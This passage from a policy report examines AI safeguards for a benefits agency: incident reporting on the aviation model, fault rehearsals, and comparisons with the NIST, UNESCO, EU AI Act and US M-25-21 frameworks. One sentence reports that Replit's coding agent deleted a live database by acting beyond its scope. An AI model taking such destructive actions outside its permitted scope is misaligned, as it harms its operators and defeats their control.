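The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally gets more than 10,000. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging and moving a painted warning that was hard to see in bad weather. The FAA says nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

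There is much less evidence on how many accidents the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented, a number that NASA calls unknowable. Other safety measures also improved over the system's 50 years. ASRS cannot order repairs, so it depends on another authority to act on its reports.

Differences between AI and aviation make aviation's reporting system harder to copy. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators. Anonymity is also harder to protect. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who wrote it because thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but a detailed account of a fault in a benefits system may identify the supplier.

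*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes that financial regulators share AI incident data with the dates removed and trading volumes given only as percentages. Withholding these details would protect companies better, but without dates nobody could tell whether a fault was spreading or which update had caused it. Confidential reporting systems can also attract false reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use AI to write convincing ones that distract regulators from real incidents.

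### Protecting the report but not the conduct

Critics can fairly object that immunity shields wrongdoing. A supplier might ignore a fault for months, report it the day before a newspaper does and escape the consequences, leaving claimants with nothing. The strength of this objection depends on what the law protects.

| Design | Can others use the report against the supplier? | Can injured people get compensation? | Main weakness |
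|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Yes | Yes, if they can prove their case | Suppliers disclose as little as possible |
| Protected report | No, but they can use logs, emails and witnesses | Yes, if other evidence proves their case | Disputes over which evidence came from the report |
| Protected report and waived fine | No, and the authority does not fine honest mistakes | Yes, if other evidence proves their case | Carelessness can go unpunished |
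| Immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure | Only for claims outside the immunity | Not from the supplier, for harm the immunity covers | Victims bear the cost of faults that the audit missed |
| No-fault compensation | They do not need it to get compensation | Yes, without proving fault | Little reason to prevent harm, unless suppliers' contributions rise with it |

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three responses to harm from AI agents: ordinary liability, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, and no-fault compensation. For benefit decisions, immunity is the hardest of the three to justify, because claimants already recover so little. No-fault compensation would help claimants most, but someone has to fund it.

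The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects reports and waives penalties for the people who file them. Its exclusions address much of the objection that this lets people escape accountability. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule or causes an accident can still lose their licence. The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so injured people can still sue.

Two other proposals combine a duty to report with protection for people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that reporting under Article 73 of the AI Act take a similar approach to EU aviation law, which has both compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identities from reports and does not punish people for reporting. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends compulsory reports of high-risk incidents, with liability protection for people who report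 in good faith.

A reasonable compromise is to treat serious incidents and near misses differently. Courts should be able to see reports of serious incidents, because people who were harmed may need them as proof. Near misses have no victims to compensate, and few would become known unless people reported them voluntarily. Those reports could go to a body with no power to punish, under a rule that protects the report but leaves the original logs available as evidence. This protection is narrower than aviation's, which also covers information derived from the report. If it covered the logs too, a supplier could report a fault early to make its own logs unusable in court.

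The benefits agency can apply the same principle to its staff without a new law. A caseworker who confirms a refusal without reading the file would face no discipline if they report the lapse within ten days, unless it was deliberate or repeated. The agency would still correct the decision and pay the claimant.

### Rehearsing the whole chain

A fallback drill shows whether caseworkers can take over, while a whole-chain rehearsal follows one simulated fault from the first wrongly refused claim until the last one is corrected. The public audit office could run the rehearsal so that the managers responsible for the safeguards do not assess their own work.

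On a Monday, the audit office puts 60 invented refusals into the caseworkers' queue. In each one, the claimant qualifies, but the system has read a four-weekly payslip as weekly. To make room, 60 ordinary refusals wait until the next day. The software blocks all letters and payments for the invented claims. The supervisor and caseworkers know that rehearsals happen but not when.

The other 540 refusals should include about 54 real mistakes, so the queue contains about 114 wrong refusals. The fallback starts at 90 rejections, so caseworkers have to catch at least 79% of the wrong refusals to trigger it. When they do, the supervisor orders the switch to manual work. Twelve caseworkers carry it out while the rest continue as normal, so that real claimants do not wait long.

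Staff then preserve the evidence and call the supplier's emergency number, making clear that this is an exercise. They should involve the authority only if it has agreed to take part. An actor playing one of the refused claimants files an appeal. Later, the audit office supplies a "repaired" version that reads four-weekly payslips correctly but misreads fortnightly ones. The evaluator should reject it, and the head of claims should not restore the system's permissions until a sound version passes.

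| What the rehearsal tests | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Invented refusals that caseworkers reject | At least 48 of 60 |
| Decision to stop | Time from the 90th rejection to the supervisor's order | 30 minutes |
| Fallback | Time from that order to the first manual decision | 30 minutes |
| Reporting | Time until the supplier has a usable first report | 24 hours |
| Re-test | The evaluator finds the new fault in the repair | Within five working days |
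| Appeal | Time until the actor gets a corrected decision | Ten working days |
| Search for similar cases | Invented claims that staff find in the logs | At least 57 of 60 |

The agency can combine these results to estimate the harm from a real fault. If caseworkers reject 48 of the 60 refusals, 12 people a day would still receive a wrong decision. Stopping the system after one day would limit the harm to 12 people, while stopping it after ten days would raise the total to 120. If the log search then found 95% of those 120 people, about six would still have to discover the mistake themselves.

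If the alarm fails on Monday, the audit office should let the exercise continue, because the appeal may still expose the fault. The office should not pass individual caseworkers' scores to their managers, because staff might then start to hide their mistakes.

A later rehearsal should include a problem that could disable several safeguards at once, such as a network failure or an unreachable supplier. If the appeals office and the fallback stop together, the agency has found a dependency that separate drills would probably have missed. The agency should assign someone to repair each failed safeguard and set a deadline, and the audit office should retest the dependency soon after the repair.

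## Checking a deployment against the NIST and UNESCO frameworks

An agency can find missing safeguards by comparing its plans with a published framework. A rehearsal cannot reveal them because it tests only the safeguards the agency already has. NIST wrote a framework for organisations that develop or use AI, and UNESCO wrote one mainly for governments.

### NIST's four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector. It divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, which applies throughout the other three, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it describes the system's purpose, its setting and the people it could affect, then makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system. Under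 Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and responds to incidents.

The benefits system might misread the payslips of people with irregular earnings. Under NIST's Map function, staff record that these people could lose their income. Under Measure, an evaluator tests the system on extra claims from this group. If the system does badly, the head of claims sends the group's claims to caseworkers under Manage, and can do so at once because the agency has already assigned that authority under Govern.

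NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each of which briefly describes something the organisation should achieve. NIST says they are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them. Most of the seven safeguards appear there in some form, but the wording is sometimes weaker than an agency might expect.

Measure 1.3, for example, calls for regular assessments by independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers, or both. The benefits agency could therefore use an analyst from its own IT department, even if the analyst's manager bought the system. Map 3.5 calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight.

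Under Measure 2.6, which is more demanding, the organisation should show that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can "fail safely", particularly when it has to work beyond the limits of its knowledge. Measure 2.7 adds an evaluation of security and resilience, which NIST's separate security guidance covers in more detail.

Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that does not perform as intended. The work people must do after a shutdown gets less attention. Manage 2.1 mentions "viable non-AI alternative systems", and Govern 6.2 calls for contingency processes in case high-risk data or AI from another company fails. The agency would need those processes if its supplier went bankrupt.

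Under Measure 3.3, users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation should build this feedback into its evaluation metrics. Manage 4.1 puts appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery and change management in one monitoring plan for the deployed system. Manage 4.3 covers telling affected communities about incidents and errors, whereas Article 73 of the AI Act does not require anyone to tell the claimants.

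No NIST subcategory explicitly calls for technical limits on what a system can access or do. Map 3.3 comes closest, since it calls for documenting the scope of the system's use. But an agent can go beyond that scope if its access allows it, as Replit's coding agent did when it deleted a live database.

NIST is revising version 1.0, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. An agency that organises its records by subcategory should note which version it used, because the numbers and wording may change.

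NIST also publishes profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or sector. It released one for generative AI in July 2024. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced another, for critical infrastructure, in an April concept note titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. This profile is due to cover fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", in which a system loses functions gradually instead of stopping all at once. It should also help operators tell their suppliers what they need. The note invites comments and sets no requirements, so a water company cannot yet use it to decide how quickly a faulty pump controller must reach a safe state.

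### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. It is broader than NIST's framework, with chapters on culture, gender and the environment, but many of its provisions apply directly to a benefits agency.

Under the Recommendation, people should make the final decision when its effects are hard or impossible to reverse, or when lives are at stake. A person should therefore make the final decision to refuse a benefit. People may choose to rely on AI in limited contexts, but they remain ultimately responsible. It should always be possible to attribute legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. States should not give AI systems legal personality, so an agency could not escape blame by treating its system as a separate actor.

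UNESCO's provision on appeals is more precise than NIST's. Under it, people should know when AI has informed a decision. They should also be able to get the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and make their case to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision".

UNESCO also recommends audits, protection for whistle-blowers and ethical impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's likely effects on people's rights and society. It says governments should set out a procedure for these assessments, particularly for public authorities, that includes external review and, where appropriate, is open to the public. It also says developers should broadly test systems that may threaten human rights before releasing them, in real-world conditions if needed.

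Other provisions concern the state itself. Governments should:

- assess whether AI is appropriate for a task before choosing a method, and prohibit uses that would violate their human rights obligations;
- have oversight authorities monitor the social and economic impact of AI in welfare and other sensitive areas;
- ensure that someone investigates and redresses harm, with strong enforcement;
- introduce liability rules, or clarify existing ones, where necessary.

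*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes the Recommendation as committing all 194 member states to its principles. This commitment is political, since the Recommendation's text recommends that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". A wrongly refused claimant could not win a court case by relying on it alone.

### Testing the readiness of countries and systems

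In December 2022, UNESCO launched two tools to help put the Recommendation into practice. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's laws, policies and institutions. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system.

UNESCO told ITU that it had worked with nearly 60 countries on the first tool, the readiness assessment, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. ITU judged that implementation was still at an early stage. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country had no finalised national AI strategy and that its institutions were somewhat fragmented. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes how India launched its own assessment with UNESCO in New Delhi. These assessments can help a government decide where to start, but they do not test any particular system.

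UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment examines particular systems. A team first considers the system's purpose and whether the task should be automated at all. It then works through UNESCO's principles, such as privacy, fairness and human oversight, usually in one or two half-day sessions. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes pilots that UNESCO ran with GobLab UAI, a Chilean university laboratory. The city of Bogotá assessed its chatbot for residents, five public bodies in Peru assessed systems in areas such as agriculture and energy regulation, and a company in Paraguay assessed a chatbot for its own data.

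Participants said the exercise made them examine things they had overlooked. In Bogotá, it raised questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether its governance of the chatbot was sufficient. UNESCO is revising the tool in response to the teams' suggestions, but the published record does not detail what changed in the systems themselves. The pilots suggest that ordinary teams can use the method to find problems, but they are weak evidence that it makes systems safer, because they rely on participants' impressions. A half-day discussion also cannot measure an error rate, so the benefits agency would still need to test thousands of claims.

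### Where each safeguard appears

The table shows where each of the seven safeguards falls in a system's life cycle and lists the closest provision in each framework and in the EU AI Act.

| Safeguard | Life-cycle stage | NIST | UNESCO | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure development | Design to retirement | Measure 2.7: evaluate security and resilience | Prevent and remove vulnerabilities throughout the life cycle | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
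| Independent evaluation | Testing, then repeated in operation | Measure 1.3: internal experts or independent assessors | Audit and external review | Article 43: the provider of a benefits system checks its own compliance |
| Bounded permissions | Design and deployment | Map 3.3 and 3.5: document the scope and human oversight | People make decisions that are hard to reverse | Article 14: people can override or stop the system |
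| Manual fallback | Prepared before deployment, used in operation | Manage 2.4 and Govern 6.2: deactivate a faulty system and plan for supplier failure | People decide whether to rely on AI | Articles 14 and 15: a stop button, with backup plans as one option |
| Appeal route | Prepared before deployment, used in operation | Measure 3.3: let people appeal and learn from the results | A member of staff can review and correct the decision | Article 86: an explanation, but no new decision |
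| Incident reporting | Operation | Manage 4.3: communicate incidents, including to affected communities | States ensure that someone investigates harm | Article 73: report serious incidents to an authority |
| Liability | After harm | None | States introduce or clarify liability rules where necessary | Article 99: fines, but no compensation |

None of the binding rules in the table would require the benefits agency to commission an independent evaluation. NIST accepts internal experts, UNESCO's call for external review is voluntary, and the AI Act lets the supplier assess its own system.

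The liability row has the least content. None of NIST's subcategories mentions compensation. Manage 1.3 lists "transferring" a risk among the possible responses, which could mean buying insurance, but insurance pays claimants only if they can establish a claim. Under Manage 1.4, organisations are meant to document the remaining risks to buyers and end users. The end users at the benefits agency are caseworkers, so the agency could follow this wording without documenting the risks to people whose benefit claims it refuses.

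UNESCO's framework deals with liability more directly than NIST's, but leaves the rules to each state. It does not specify who must prove what, which losses qualify for compensation or how claimants should be paid. An agency could therefore follow both frameworks closely, and claimants could still bear most of their losses.

### A binding rule for US federal agencies

Governments can also make this kind of guidance binding. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set minimum practices for US federal agencies. The White House budget office memorandum, known as M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

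Before deployment, an agency must test such a system and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and collect feedback. It must offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and provide a fail-safe where practicable. An official must sign to accept the remaining risk. An agency that cannot see the supplier's code or model must test the system another way, such as sending inputs and checking the outputs.

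If the benefits agency were federal, its system would probably qualify even though caseworkers confirm the refusals, because human oversight does not by itself exempt a system. The memorandum does not cover US state agencies, which run many benefit programmes.

Under the memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can allow a small, temporary pilot without the full set of practices, and can waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The independent reviewer of the impact assessment works inside the agency and need only have had no part in developing the system. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so if an agency denied someone an appeal, that person could not enforce the memorandum.

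Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices for high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the replies and public records of the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not follow the practices. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others.

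NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. Five departments, including Homeland Security and Commerce, which oversees NIST, had neither replied nor posted an updated inventory.

The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, so it no longer had to apply the practices to them. The reclassification may have been correct, since both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, and may not have been a principal basis for any important decision. But when the organisation that classifies a system would also have to do the extra work the stricter category requires, someone outside it should check the classification.

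The memorandum got some agencies to stop using AI systems, something a voluntary framework cannot compel. Its weakness is that the government checks itself. The AI Act gives outside authorities more power, but its main duties for benefits systems do not apply yet. In the meantime, an agency can make parts of the NIST framework binding on its supplier by writing them into the contract.

### Gaps at the benefits agency

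The benefits agency could tick every row of the table if it limits its system's permissions, commissions an outside evaluation, rehearses its fallback, opens an appeal route, reports incidents and negotiates liability terms with its supplier. Comparing these safeguards with the wording of the frameworks would still reveal gaps.

The agency has never shown that it should use AI for this task. UNESCO wants public authorities to ask first whether to use AI at all, and NIST notes that a system meant to replace human work needs a human baseline for comparison. Suppose caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse 1% of claims. The system, at 3%, would then wrongly refuse 200 more claims a week before any review, and the agency would have to weigh those against the cost of 140 more caseworkers. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 4%, the system is more accurate.

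The agency can find out which is true from the 120 claims a week that caseworkers already decide without seeing the system's recommendation. Picking those claims at random would give it a representative sample of 3,000 after 25 weeks. Experts can then check the caseworkers' decisions and the system's recommendations against the evidence.

Claimants had no part in designing the system, and the agency takes their complaints only once it is in use. If a few claimants had seen the form before launch, they might have pointed out that their employers pay them every four weeks. OECD research on AI in social security found promising pilot projects but continuing gaps in strategy, coordination and inclusive engagement.

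The agency also protects caseworkers who report their own mistakes, but not those who report a manager for ignoring a failed test. Staff may know about such a decision months before an evaluator does, so the agency needs a way for them to report it to the public audit office without risking their jobs.

Retirement is also missing, although Govern 1.7 in NIST's framework calls for procedures to phase out systems safely. If the agency changes supplier, the old one deletes its logs, and a later appeal reveals a fault, the agency will have no way to find the other people it affected. The contract should require the supplier to keep the logs and a working copy of the model until the last appeal deadline has passed. The agency should also check that the old system's access keys no longer work.

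### What to do, but not how well

Critics of such frameworks object that they tell organisations what to do but not how well to do it. The benefits agency could satisfy the wording of several subcategories with very different safeguards:

| Subcategory | A minimal answer | An answer with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Map 3.5, human oversight | A policy says that caseworkers confirm every refusal. | Caseworkers catch at least 80% of the wrong refusals that auditors plant. |
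| Measure 1.3, assessment | An in-house analyst reads the supplier's test results once a year. | An outside evaluator tests 3,000 random claims and reports on vulnerable groups separately. |
| Measure 3.3, appeals | The website has a form, and managers count the appeals. | Reviewers decide within ten working days, and staff search for similar cases. |
| Manage 2.4, deactivation | The supplier switches the system off on request. | A supervisor orders the switch within 30 minutes of the trigger. |

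These differences can matter a lot in a case like the earlier payslip fault, which causes 200 wrong refusals a week. At an agency with the stricter standard, the first successful appeal comes after two weeks, when the fault has affected 400 people. Staff stop the fault that day and search the logs for everyone affected. If they find 95% of them, about 20 people remain without the benefit. Another agency takes ten weeks to decide an appeal and corrects only disputed claims. By then the fault has affected 2,000 people, and if one in ten appeals, the other 1,800 have no prospect of a correction.

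Leaving out the numbers makes sense because a robotaxi may have to respond to a failure within seconds, while a benefits agency has hours. NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to accept. Organisations should follow the rules of their sector, or define a reasonable tolerance if there are no such rules.

NIST does not set one threshold for everybody, which leaves an organisation free to call its own error rate reasonable. NIST acknowledges that using its framework will not by itself provide the right incentives. UNESCO also recognises the lack of common standards, and wants states and international organisations to develop some with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". Until those standards exist, a benefits agency, for example, can write a number and a deadline beside each NIST subcategory and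 have the public audit office approve them before launch.

### Whether adoption reduces harm

There is little direct evidence that organisations cause less harm after adopting either framework. In 2023, NIST left evaluating its framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check periodically whether it had improved their own risk management. The UNESCO pilots recorded what participants learned but did not record whether fewer people were harmed. Some federal agencies stopped using systems because of M-25-21, but nobody knows how much harm those systems would have caused.

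*AI in Public Sector* (2026), a report by civil society groups and academics in the UNESCO CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, found significant gaps between existing commitments to transparency and accountability and what happens when public bodies deploy AI. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 OECD countries use AI in at least one area of government, but that difficulty in measuring its impact limits their decisions.

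Introducing a framework in stages would test its effect more fairly than comparing organisations that follow it with those that don't, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt one. Suppose a ministry runs 20 benefit offices that all use the same AI system. It picks ten at random to adopt the framework this year, and the other ten follow next year. Before and after the first group adopts it, reviewers check 500 randomly chosen refusals from each office, without knowing which group the office is in.

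If both groups start with 10% of refusals wrong and the first group falls to 8%, reviewers would find about 400 errors in the first group and 500 in the other. Random sampling alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but the ministry should check that one or two unusual offices do not account for it. The ministry should also count delays and wrong approvals, since an office could reduce its wrong refusals by taking longer over every claim or approving almost everyone.
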